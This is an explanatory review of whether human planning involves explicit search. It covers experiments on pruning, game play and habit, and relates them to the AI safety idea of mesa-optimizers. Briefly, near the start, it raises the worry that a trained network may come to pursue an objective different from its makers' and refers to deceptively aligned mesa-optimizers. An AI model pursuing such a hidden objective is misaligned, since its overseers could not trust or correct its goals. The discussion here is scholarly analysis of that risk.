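# Whether human thinking contains explicit search, and what that implies for AI systems that learn to plan

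## What counts as explicit search, and why the human case is used as evidence about AI

Explicit search means generating several candidate actions or plans, predicting the outcome of each, scoring the outcomes and choosing by the score. A conventional chess program, for example, lists the legal moves, works out positions they could lead to, scores each position and plays the move with the best prospects. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for about a century over how far human thinking resembles explicit search. A person on the way to an appointment may imagine several routes and compare them, but may also turn left at the usual corner because that has always worked, or arrive at a good plan without comparing it with another.

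AI safety researchers are also interested in this question. Engineers choose a numerical objective for a modern neural network, and a training algorithm, usually gradient descent, adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) in small steps that improve its performance on that objective. Because the engineers don't write the decision procedure themselves, they have to find out after training whether the network searches or only maps situations to good responses. People are the most familiar example of capable planners that no engineer designed, so arguments about what training might produce often begin with them.

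### People as the standard example of a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the vocabulary for this debate. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches possible settings of the weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. If it produces a network that also searches, using an objective of its own, that network is a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". The worry is that the network's objective could differ from the one its makers trained it on.

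By this definition, whether a system searches depends on its internal computation rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any algorithm; the person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training selects an ordinary image classifier for low error, but the classifier does no selecting itself. TreeQN, by contrast, is a learning agent whose designers built a tree search into its computations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training could in principle produce a similar algorithm in a network whose designers did not build one in.

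Their example is biological evolution, which selects organisms, roughly, for how well they pass on their genes. Plants rely on heuristics that evolution has selected, while human brains also run their own goal-directed optimization. This lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers, and things that make them less likely to pass on their genes, such as deciding not to have children. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an essay for general readers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that since evolution got from insects that execute fixed routines to humans, gradient descent could in theory get from image classifiers to mesa-optimizers.

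Hubinger and colleagues rely only lightly on the comparison with humans. They call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. But even an existence proof needs an example that has the property in question, and Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) argued that people do not have it. Most human optimization is implicit, he wrote, so by the paper's own definition people are "clearly not mesa optimizers". In the discussion that followed, he guessed that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before an action. The heuristics that propose those alternatives would then do most of the optimizing, and he saw little reason to think that even the final comparison used an explicit objective. One reply was that some human optimization is plainly explicit, as when somebody works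 out how to get out of debt. Barnett had already granted that a person who lists every option in a spreadsheet with its cost and picks the cheapest would qualify.

The disagreement is about how much of ordinary thinking is explicit search, which is an empirical question. If people search a good deal, they are evidence that a selection process with no foresight can produce a system that searches. If they seldom do, they are evidence that a system can become very capable mostly by other means, and anyone who expects trained networks to search needs a different argument. Evolution also differs from gradient descent, because gradient descent sets a network's weights directly while evolution works through a genome. Arguments about what training favours depend partly on that difference. Whether a system has to search in order to be dangerous is a separate dispute.

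### Decision trees, policies and values

Most experiments on human planning borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward by trial and error. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as a junction on a road. An action is something the agent can do there. It leads to a new state, sometimes only with a certain probability, and may bring reward. The agent's decision tree is the branching set of action sequences open to it, with the present state at the root and the end points as leaves. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A value function estimates the total future reward expected from a state, or from taking a given action in that state.

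An agent with good values has an easy choice, since it only has to compare the numbers for the actions in front of it. The difficulty lies in getting the numbers. Model-based control computes them from knowledge of what leads to what. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give the computation in one line:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × ( R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′) )

Here s is the present state, a is the action being considered, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking it. A possible next state is written s′, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching it, and R(s, a, s′) is the expected reward for that transition. The actions available in the next state are a′, and "max" is the highest value among them. Σ sums the results over all possible next states. Because Q appears on both sides, an agent can compute it by following the tree down until the branches end. Many versions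 also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor, omitted here for simplicity.

Model-free control does without any such calculation. The agent keeps a stored value for each action and corrects it after each experience. In Q-learning, a widely used algorithm of this kind, the correction is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old stored value. Here r is the reward the agent actually received, s′ is the state it reached, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience shifts the stored value. The part in the outer brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than the stored value implied. The formula contains neither T nor R. In Morris and Cushman's example, a model-based driver has learned that a left turn leads to Cedar Street, while a model-free driver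 has learned only that turning left here is good.

Psychologists drew a similar distinction before these equations came into use. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes that work, in which an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the agent wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is a response that a situation triggers and that persists even when the agent no longer wants its outcome. Many researchers treat model-free control as the formal counterpart of habit, although Morris and Cushman note that others dispute the match.

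### A two-step journey

A small example shows how the two kinds of control differ. In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw describes a rat in a maze with two successive choice points and rewards of 5, 0, 0 and 1 at the four ends. The same rewards can be used for a traveller who leaves home by one road to the market or another to the harbour. At the market, a left turn earns 5 and a right turn earns 0. At the harbour, a left turn earns 0 and a right turn earns 1. Each road always leads to the same place, so all the probabilities are 1, and the first leg earns no reward.

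A model-based traveller computes that heading for the market is worth 5, the better of the two outcomes available there (5 and 0), and that heading for the harbour is worth 1. A model-free traveller has stored the same two values through long practice. Both go to the market and turn left, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching.

The reward of 5 now moves to the left turn at the harbour, and both travellers hear the news before they set out. The model-based traveller updates the entries for R and recomputes the values. The market is now worth 0 and the harbour 5, so on the next trip this traveller goes to the harbour and turns left. The news changes nothing for the model-free traveller, because it has no stored record of where the reward was. With a learning rate of 0.5, its values develop as follows.

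| | Stored value of heading for the market | Stored value of turning left there |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | 5 |
| After trip 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| After trip 2 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| After trip 3 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| After trip 4 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| After trip 5 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

The first disappointment lowers only the stored value of the left turn, and the loss affects the choice made at home a step later. On the sixth trip, the market's stored value has dropped below the harbour's value of 1 for the first time, so the traveller goes to the harbour. There it turns right and collects 1, because its stored value for the left turn is still 0. It will keep collecting 1 until it happens to try the left turn, which is why practical versions of the algorithm add some random choices.

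Computing values afresh allows more flexible behavior, but it takes time and memory, and the search tree grows quickly with each further step. Looking up a stored number takes almost no computation. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a model-free system as one that needs little computation to run but cannot change its policy until it has experienced the consequences of the old one.

Daw gives reasons not to equate model-based control with search too quickly. A network can solve the first equation above in parallel. If it has one unit for each pair of state and action, connected according to the transition probabilities, and receives the rewards as input, it settles on all the values together without following any single path. This is infeasible for chess, which has far too many positions. Storage blurs the distinction too, because an agent can reuse the results of an earlier search,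 and it will then be as slow to react to changes as if it had never had a model. It can also look two steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond. The model-based traveller's quick change of course therefore shows that it used knowledge of the roads and rewards, but not how it used that knowledge.

### Two meanings of "search"

Hubinger and colleagues admit that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer, and "search", the central word in their own definition, has proved just as hard to define. Two essays published within days of each other on the forum LessWrong define it very differently. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. John Wentworth (2022), in *What’s General-Purpose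 Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines it as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He leaves open how the process finds the plan. The important property for him is that the process can be retargeted by giving it a different goal.

Vendrov and Wentworth agree that some algorithms count as search, though for different reasons. One is A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. It keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining, where the estimate can be the straight-line distance to the destination. Vendrov considers it a central example of search because on realistic problems it evaluates its objective on a vast number of candidates. Wentworth counts it because it accepts any start and end point.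 He adds that A* does not invent and grade complete routes from Los Angeles to Seattle either; it solves smaller problems, such as how to reach Sacramento, and builds on the answers. Both also count gradient descent as search, for the same respective reasons.

A thermostat compares a reading with a set temperature and switches the heating on or off. Vendrov uses it as his central counter-example to explicit search, and it would fail Wentworth's definition because it accepts only one narrow type of goal. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) had already proposed a general distinction. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each before committing to one, whereas a control process acts on the world and can take only one path. A guided missile may contain a simple model of its target's movements and still compute its course by formula, without comparing options. A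 chess program is a controller, since each move in a real game counts, but it contains a selection process. Demski pointed out that the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* covers only selection, and he did not think this choice was obviously right.

Definitions of search differ on whether it includes the way a person plans a trip to the grocery store. In Wentworth's example, the shopper settles one part of the plan at a time instead of comparing whole trips. The shopper has a tight calendar and a dozen stores to choose from, so the time is chosen before the store. Frozen food must go straight home, which favours a slot at the end of the day, and the shopper then picks whichever store is nearby. Each step rules out a large part of the possible plans. Wentworth considers this search at its best, and the same person could plan almost any other errand this way. Vendrov supposes that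 human problem solvers directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, where A* or gradient descent would evaluate millions, and calls such reasoning "not very search-like".

Each definition has its awkward cases. Vendrov raised Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations by direct calculation, without trying out possible answers. Calling that search seemed odd to him, yet Wentworth's wording appeared to include it. Another reader thought the wording would also include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That helps with the lookup table, but it is unclear how many kinds of problem make a broad range. Counting whole plans, on the other hand, may miss smaller candidates. A commenter on Wentworth's essay remarked that a person or computer still has to run through the stores to find an open one. Wentworth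 agreed that trying things out works well once the problem is small, but held that most of the work lies in making it small. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) makes a related point about chess. A player may look through the opponent's threats instead of through moves, in which case the candidates are not solutions to the problem.

Both sides can therefore accept that the shopper considers a few free evenings and rejects some of them. They disagree only about whether that small comparison counts as explicit search when constraints and rules of thumb determine the rest of the plan.

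### Four tests for search

Observing the outcome will seldom be enough to tell whether a person, an animal or a network has searched. As *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* notes, behaviour that looks planned can come from values learned by trial and error, from plain repetition of an earlier choice in the same situation, or from strategies that rely on working memory. The definition of explicit search given at the start breaks down into four questions, which one can put to any kind of evidence:

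1. Does the system represent several candidate actions or plans?
2. Does it predict their outcomes with a model of what leads to what?
3. Does it score those outcomes?
4. Does its choice follow the scores, and does it change when the goal changes?

The requirement for several candidates comes from Vendrov's side of the argument, and the requirement about changing goals comes from Wentworth's. Two candidates are enough, and a candidate may be part of a plan, such as a free evening. The model-free traveller shows why all four questions are needed. It has a number for each of two roads and takes the road with the higher number, but it predicts nothing and keeps going to the market after the reward has moved. Barnett describes a similar network that steps towards the nearest key in a maze and selects only by taking the largest of its output values. The guided missile has a model but no candidates.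 Gauss-Jordan elimination also has no candidates, though it gives a new answer for every new set of equations. The grocery shopper passes if they compared two evenings and ruled one out because they thought food would melt, but fails if a suitable evening just came to mind.

Researchers who look for planning in practice use different standards, so a system may count as planning by one and not by another. *Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex links abstract planning to motor execution*, a neuroscience study, comes close to the four questions when it describes planning as simulating possible behaviours, predicting their outcomes and evaluating those outcomes against one's goals. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require three things of a trained network: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and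 act under their influence. The network doesn't need a separate world model, as long as it predicts consequences by some method. A network that forms a single plan, detects a fault in it and repairs it could meet these requirements without comparing plans. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a weaker standard, by which a language model plans if it represents a later word at an earlier point in the text and that representation influences the words in between. For example, a model might settle on "rabbit" as a rhyme before it writes the line, without having to consider any other word.

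Writers have used the word "explicit" in different ways. Hubinger and colleagues apply it to the objective. Barnett took it to mean that one could easily extract the information, and predicted that nobody would easily extract a coherent objective from a human brain. A reader asked him whether an objective encoded in the connections of a neural network would count. Vendrov agreed with a critic that "explicit search" is a misleading phrase for what trained networks do, and decided to write "search" alone. The four tests require only that candidates, predictions and scores exist as distinguishable states of the system while it is deciding, so that an experimenter could in principle find and alter them. These states need not be conscious or verbal, and Wentworth supposes that most of the shopper's reasoning is subconscious. This sense of "explicit" excludes a system that only stores the result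 of a comparison made earlier, through evolution, training or past experience.

These states can be hard to recognise in practice. NicholasKees and janus warn that an experiment to detect candidates only tests whether the system holds them in a format its method can read. If it finds none, the system may be storing them in another form. If it finds some, the method may have detected something that just tends to occur alongside them. Changing the supposed candidate and seeing whether the choice also changes is a way to check.

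## The view that people search a decision tree

Many cognitive scientists think that people plan by explicitly searching a small part of the decision tree. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs and studied human reasoning, gave this view its classic form in work from the 1950s to their 1972 book on human problem solving. They described a problem as a set of states and a set of operators, which turn one state into another. A person solves the problem by finding a series of operators that leads from the starting state to the goal. Most problems have far too many states to go through, so Newell and Simon held that people use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search selectively. In means-ends analysis, for example, the solver picks out a difference between the present state and the goal and applies an operator that usually reduces it. If something prevents this,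 removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. Newell and Simon tested their account by asking people to think aloud while solving puzzles and comparing the transcripts with the steps of a computer program.

This idea of search is broader than explicit search, because a person can work through one difference after another without scoring two rival plans, as Wentworth's grocery shopper does. Later research mostly adopted a narrower picture, in which the planner builds a decision tree and compares its branches. In a February 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues call tree search the "dominant framework" for modelling planning. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues likewise write in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) that most cognitive theories assume that planning requires some form of tree search. Both remarks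 describe how researchers model planning. It is harder to establish that people plan this way because, as Kuperwajs and colleagues point out, nobody can observe planning directly.

The case for tree search rests largely on people's mistakes. With K options at each of N decisions, there are K^N possible sequences. Two options and eight decisions give 256, while thirty options and four decisions give 810,000. Nobody could examine them all, so anyone who thinks that people search has to explain which branches they skip. A planner that skips branches will miss any good outcomes on them, and an experimenter can test for this by putting the best outcome on a branch the planner is expected to skip.

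### Pruning after a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers a planning task with six states, shown as boxes on a screen. In each box, volunteers could press one of two keys, and each key always led to the same other box. They practised until they could reliably get from any box to any other in a given number of moves. The experimenters then gave each move a fixed payoff: a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a large loss, which was 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the volunteer's group. Each round started in a random box, and volunteers tried to earn as much as possible over a set number of moves, from two to eight. In half of the rounds, they had to enter their last two to four moves together, without seeing any results in between.

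Some large gains came after large losses. From one of the boxes, a player with three moves left could take the large loss, lose another 20 pence and then gain 140. Another route avoided the large loss and lost 20 in total. The two routes came out equal when the large loss was 140, but when it was 70, the first route earned 50, so a player who stopped considering that route at the large loss gave up 70 pence.

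Huys and colleagues compared several models of how players valued their moves. Because every move has a certain outcome, the model-based equation needs no probabilities of reaching different states, and the models add a single new factor:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − γ) × max Q(s′, a′)

As before, R is the immediate payoff and "max" picks the best action in the next state. The new term, γ, is the probability that the planner stops here and counts all later payoffs as zero. If γ is 0, the planner looks all the way to the end. The pruning model has two such probabilities. γ_G, for general pruning, applies after ordinary moves, and γ_S, for specific pruning, applies after a large loss. If people prune in response to losses, γ_S should be larger than γ_G.

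Suppose, for illustration, that γ_G is 0.2 and γ_S is 0.5. Consider the route that loses 70, loses 20 and then gains 140. From the second move, the route is worth −20 + 0.8 × 140 = 92. From the first, it is worth −70 + 0.5 × 92 = −24. The planner therefore rejects a route that would have earned 50 and takes the mild one, which loses 20. If the stopping probability had been 0.2 throughout, the first route would have been worth 3.6, and the planner would have taken it.

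In 77% of choices, the model that always looked ahead to the end gave the higher value to the move the person made. Adding a single stopping probability improved the fit, even after a penalty for the extra parameter, and adding a separate one for large losses improved it again. A habit model, which learned values from past rewards without looking ahead, did far worse. The best model predicted 91% of choices, but besides search it included an attraction to boxes that had usually led to gains. One box was normally worth entering at a loss of 20 because the gain of 140 came next. When players had only one move left and could not collect that gain, they still entered the box about 40% of the time, although the other key would have gained them 20.

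Specific pruning exceeded general pruning in 40 of the 46 players, and its strength did not differ detectably between the groups, although it cost players money in two groups and nothing in the third. Huys and colleagues therefore call it Pavlovian, meaning that a large loss triggers it as a reflex, whether or not pruning increases earnings. Players might also avoid these routes because they dislike losses, even after looking to the end of them. To test this, the researchers gave each gain and loss its own weight in the model. Players treated large losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but pruning still improved the fit. Players who faced losses of 70 also often took the loss in the three-move problem, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. A dislike of losses alone should have affected both choices equally.

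Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, repeated the task with 30 depressed and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned to a similar degree after large losses, and pruning was unrelated to the severity of depression, whereas the 2012 experiment had found a link with mild depressive symptoms. Every large loss in the new experiment was 140, so the result confirms that people prune, but not that they keep pruning when it leaves them worse off. The best version of the model was also different this time, with separate weights for gains and losses and no term for attraction to familiar boxes. The pruning parameter therefore looks more dependable than the rest of the model.

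### A search model of four-in-a-row

A tree with at most 256 sequences is small enough that people might handle it in many ways. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a harder problem. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions, but its rules take only a minute to learn.

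Their model of a human player starts with a quick way to score a board. It counts patterns: two adjacent pieces with room to grow into four, two separated pieces on an otherwise empty line of four squares, three pieces on a line with the fourth square empty, and a completed four. Each kind of pattern has its own weight. When it is the player's own turn, the score is

V = centre score + C × (weighted count of own patterns) − (weighted count of the opponent's patterns) + noise

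The centre score is higher for pieces nearer the middle of the board. C accounts for a pattern being worth more to the player about to move, who can complete three in a row before the opponent blocks it. The model then chooses a move as follows.

1. It randomly drops some patterns, which then go unnoticed for the whole of that decision. This stands for lapses of attention.
2. It generates every legal move from the current position and scores the resulting boards.
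3. It prunes any move that scores too far below the best one.
4. It passes the scores back up the tree, on the assumption that each player will choose what is best for them.
5. It follows the line of play that now looks best for both sides to its end, and repeats steps 2 to 4 from there. After each repetition, there is a fixed probability that it stops.
6. It plays the move with the highest score.

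The fifth step makes this a best-first search, which explores whichever branch currently looks most promising. In an example from the paper, two moves have scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model first explores the move worth 2.3 and finds three replies, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. The opponent would choose the reply that leaves 0.3, so the move's score drops to 0.3 and the model explores the other move next. The model can also make blunders that look human. It prunes before it checks whether anybody has won, so it may discard a winning move if it has dropped the pattern that makes the move a win.

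Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model's ten parameters to each of 40 people and tested it on moves they had left out of the fitting. It picked the person's actual move 40.8% of the time, in a game that starts with 36 empty squares. They also compared it with 22 variants and found that it needed pattern scoring, tree search and dropped patterns. The version without a tree scores the boards one move ahead and plays the move with the best score. It differed most from the full model in positions with several reasonable moves, where a player has to look far ahead to tell which is good. In one of these positions, the move it chose loses, while the full model's move holds the draw through a forced sequence of ten moves.

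The researchers used the same model to study practice. Thirty people played over five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, even though they played slightly faster in later sessions. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers estimate that deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer dropped patterns for 46, while the quality of the pattern weights did not improve. Among 1,000 people who played on a mobile app, depth also increased over their first 100 games. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) treat the result as a contribution to a long debate, which began with chess, over whether experts mainly search further or recognise more. The two may be connected, since van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising patterns better lets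 experts evaluate more positions in the same time.

"Planning depth" here is the average length of the line of play that the fitted model rates best when the researchers run it with a person's parameters on 5,482 board positions. For most people, this is between four and six moves, which is more than players themselves report and more than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons to treat this estimate with caution. The noise in the scores adds up along a branch, so the later moves of a plan are only loosely planned. The model also stops at random and often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When they added a rule that stops the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell, and they could not determine the rule's threshold from people's choices. The finding that depth increases with expertise is better supported than the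 number of moves, because it held under every threshold they tried.

Brain damage offers another way to examine the parts of the model. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) gave the game to ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients played worse than eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people, and they overlooked more patterns than either group. Their estimated depth was lower than that of the other patients, but not significantly different from that of the healthy group (p = 0.073). The quality of their pattern weights did not differ significantly from either group's, though the p-values, 0.072 and 0.078, were close to the one for depth. With so few patients, the study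 is fairly good evidence that the damage causes oversights, but much weaker evidence that it affects search without affecting evaluation.

### Depth matched to the problem

Eluchans and colleagues asked whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Players traced a path on a phone through a grid of connected points. They had to collect every gem within 60 seconds and could not visit a point twice, although they could back up and try again. The researchers analysed data from 65 people who had attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems.

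Eluchans and colleagues measured planning depth in gems. A planner of depth 1 always takes the shortest path to a single gem, which solves some problems and leads to a dead end in others. A planner of depth 5 finds the shortest path through five gems before it moves. They wrote eight planners that differed only in depth, and defined each problem's minimum depth as the smallest at which a planner could solve it. They then compared the planners with what each person did before first backing up. At all eight levels of difficulty, the planner that best matched people's behaviour on most problems was the one with the minimum depth required. If people had always planned three gems ahead, they should have resembled the depth-3 planner at every level.

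This suggests that people plan about as much as a problem requires. But all eight planners search, so the comparison can show only which search depth fits best, assuming that people search. The whole grid was visible, and a player who simply saw a path that worked would look the same in the data as one who had calculated five gems ahead. Eluchans and colleagues mention a similar dispute about the travelling salesman problem, in which people look for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. People often find very good routes, and one explanation is that they use the overall shape of the layout without looking far ahead.

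### New games and very shallow search

The players in these experiments had practised. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, published in *Nature* in July 2026, Collins, Zhang and colleagues studied more than 1,000 participants and 121 board games, nearly all of which were new to the players. The games resembled tic-tac-toe, but the board size and the length of the winning line varied, and some games had odd rules. In one kind, only diagonal lines counted, and in another, the first player to complete a line lost.

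Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, considers each legal move but does not look beyond it. It scores the move by

value = 2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + 2^(1 − ξ)

Here n₁ is the length of the longest useful line the move would create, plus 1 if the move wins the game. The second term covers defence. In it, n₂ is the length of the line the opponent could have made on the same square, minus 0.5 because people tend to prefer attack. The model does not subtract the 0.5 if that line would have won the game. The distance from the centre of the board, ξ, runs from 0 to 1. The model then chooses a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to e raised to its value.

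Suppose four in a row wins, and a player is choosing between two squares halfway from the centre. One would make three in a row for the player and stop the opponent from making two, so its value is 8 + 2.8 + 1.4 = 12.2. The other would make two in a row and stop the opponent from making three, so its value is 4 + 5.7 + 1.4 = 11.1. The model is about three times as likely to choose the first square as the second.

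The model evaluates a whole game by playing it against itself a few times in this way and averaging the results, counting a win for the first player as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the first player wins four times out of six, draws once and loses once, the expected payoff is 0.5.

In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules of games they had not played and estimated the chances of a draw and of the first player winning. Collins and colleagues converted these answers into expected payoffs and compared them with several models. The R² values below give the share of the game-to-game variation in people's average judgements that each model accounts for.

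| Model | How it chooses moves | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | One step of look-ahead, with some randomness | 0.81 |
| Expert Gamer | About five steps of look-ahead | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Large numbers of simulated continuations, mostly of promising moves | 0.60 |
| Intuitive Gamer without randomness | One step of look-ahead, always taking the top-scoring move | 0.53 |
| Random Gamer | Any legal move | 0.47 |

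The judgements of half the participants predicted those of the other half with an R² of 0.82, so the Intuitive Gamer did about as well as any model could. The estimate of six simulated games comes from how much people disagreed with one another. Their answers should have been nearly identical if everyone had simulated hundreds of games, and much more varied than they were if everyone had simulated just one. Five to seven simulations best matched the observed disagreement. Better planning would not have brought the models closer to people. The researchers could work out the result of perfect play for 78 of the games, and it accounted for only 62% of the variation in people's judgements.

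The same pattern appeared when people played. In 1,808 first-time matches, the Intuitive Gamer on average assigned the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability that random play did. It had the largest weight in a mixture of the three models for 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and some games in which completing a line loses. Models that searched deeper did nearly as well late in a match, when fewer moves remained to consider.

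One step of look-ahead is still explicit search by the four tests. The model takes several candidate moves, computes how each would change the lines on the board, scores the results and chooses by the scores. If the rules change so that only diagonals count, its scores change without any practice. But it searches very little. According to Collins and colleagues, it evaluates about 500 times fewer board positions than the Expert Gamer when it plays against itself. The six simulated games add long predictions but no search over plans, since each follows a single sequence of moves and the model uses them only to judge how a game is likely to go. Most of the model's skill comes from its scoring rule, which already favours making long lines and blocking the opponent's. This resembles Barnett's picture, in which heuristics settle most of the decision before the final comparison.

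Search with so little look-ahead is also hard to distinguish from a policy. The model can compute n₁ and n₂ from the current board without representing the next one, so a fixed rule that scored every empty square and picked one with a high score would make the same moves. A player who searches works out the consequences of a move from the rules, while one who follows a policy just responds to how the board looks. In a game nobody has played before, the player must at least have used the rules to decide which patterns matter.

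### From a good fit to a process in the head

Most of this evidence comes from researchers fitting a search model to people's choices and finding that it predicts them better than rival models do. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe this as the main method in the field. Unless the rivals include good models that don't use search, the better fit doesn't support the conclusion that people search.

Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, built such a rival for four-in-a-row by training neural networks on nearly ten million games from the mobile app to predict a person's next move from the current board. The networks pass information through their layers in one direction and have no built-in tree. On games held back for testing, the largest network gave people's moves about 1.35 times the probability the search model did. The researchers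 then used positions where the network succeeded and the search model failed to improve the search model. One change, to how the search model weighs defence, closed about a tenth of the gap.

The network's better fit does not show that people play four-in-a-row without search, because a network with millions of adjustable weights can learn to imitate the output of almost any process, including search. Training may even have produced something like search inside the network. But the result does weaken the argument that people must search because the search model predicted their moves less well without its tree. That poorer fit shows that four simple kinds of pattern and a preference for the centre, applied one move ahead, are not enough to explain people's moves, but a richer way of recognising good moves might explain them without search.

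The pruning result has a similar weakness. Huys and colleagues describe a planner that goes through sequences one by one and breaks off at a large loss. Averaging over every possible set of cuts would have been impractical, so the equation they fitted instead multiplies the value of the future by a fixed factor. They note that this equation also exactly solves a different decision problem. A person who never broke off a line of thought, but cared less about anything that came after a large loss, would fit it equally well. The kind of network Daw describes, which computes all the values in parallel, would too. The data therefore show that people neglect what follows a loss, but not that they examined the sequences one at a time. The habit model's poor fit does make it unlikely that they relied on stored values alone.

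Estimates of depth depend even more on the choice of model. Van Opheusden and colleagues used a game that is also among the 121 assembled by Collins and colleagues. In van Opheusden and colleagues' model, players look four to six moves ahead, with an average of roughly five even in the first session of practice, whereas beginners in the other model look one move ahead. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the first session included half an hour of games and Collins and colleagues observed only first matches. But the two models can also explain the same bad move differently. It could result from noise and dropped patterns in a deep search, as in the first model, or from a search that is shallow and partly random, as in the second.

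Response times and eye movements can also help to show whether people search. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that people took longer to move when the researchers' model built a larger tree, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model visited during its search matched the squares people looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. The match held for squares the model reached up to seven moves ahead. A player who only reacted to the current board would have no obvious reason to take longer when the model's tree was larger, unless positions that need more search are also harder to read. The same doubt applies to the eye movements, because the squares that matter later in a line of play are often next to a threat that is already visible.

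Some experiments reveal which moves people consider by giving them a board to try moves on. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* let people try out moves on a spare board before committing to one in *k*-in-a-row puzzles. People tried only a limited number of moves, and their accuracy fell much more slowly than the puzzles grew in complexity. They mostly pursued winning chances that their own last move had created, so they missed the opponent's winning moves. These people were plainly searching and pruning, but they had a board to do it on. Collins and colleagues also gave the people who judged unfamiliar games an optional board for placing pieces, so some of the half-dozen games that their model attributes to mental simulation may have been played on the screen.

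## The view that people mostly rely on stored values, habits and recognition

Other researchers hold that explicit search is slow and that people get through most of the day without it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) begin a review of habits with a professor who, perhaps thinking about a research project, tries to enter his building through a door he has used for years, although he knows it recently closed for renovations. In most modern accounts of habit, according to Wood and colleagues, the context triggers the response directly, so the professor probably did not compare that door with one that was still open.

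A person can act without search by comparing stored values, responding to a cue out of habit, or recognising a type of situation and doing what usually works in it. The evidence for each is different, and the evidence for human habits is weaker than everyday experience suggests.

### Learning a route by reinforcement alone

Neuroscientists have a detailed theory of how a brain could learn a sequence of actions without looking ahead. It concerns dopamine neurons, cells deep in the brain that send dopamine to many other regions. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded from these cells in monkeys. They fired in a brief burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead, and if the juice did not arrive, their firing dipped. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the prediction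 error in model-free learning would rise and fall in the same way.

Suppose a rat has to make two correct turns in a maze to reach food worth 10. All its stored values start at 0, and its learning rate is 0.2. The first time it happens to reach the food, the error at the second turn is 10 − 0 = 10, so the stored value of that turn rises by 0.2 × 10, to 2. On the next run, the first turn brings no food, but it leads to a junction where the best stored value is now 2. The error is 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, so the value of the first turn rises to 0.4. At the second turn the error is 10 − 2 = 8, so its value rises to 3.6. After many runs, both values approach 10 and the errors approach 0.

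Value has spread backwards from the food, one step per run. The rat now takes the right route, although it has no record of where either turn leads. In 1911, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a simpler rule, the Law of Effect, by which a reward strengthens the link between a situation and the response that came before the reward. Daw describes the dopamine theory as a more elaborate version of this idea.

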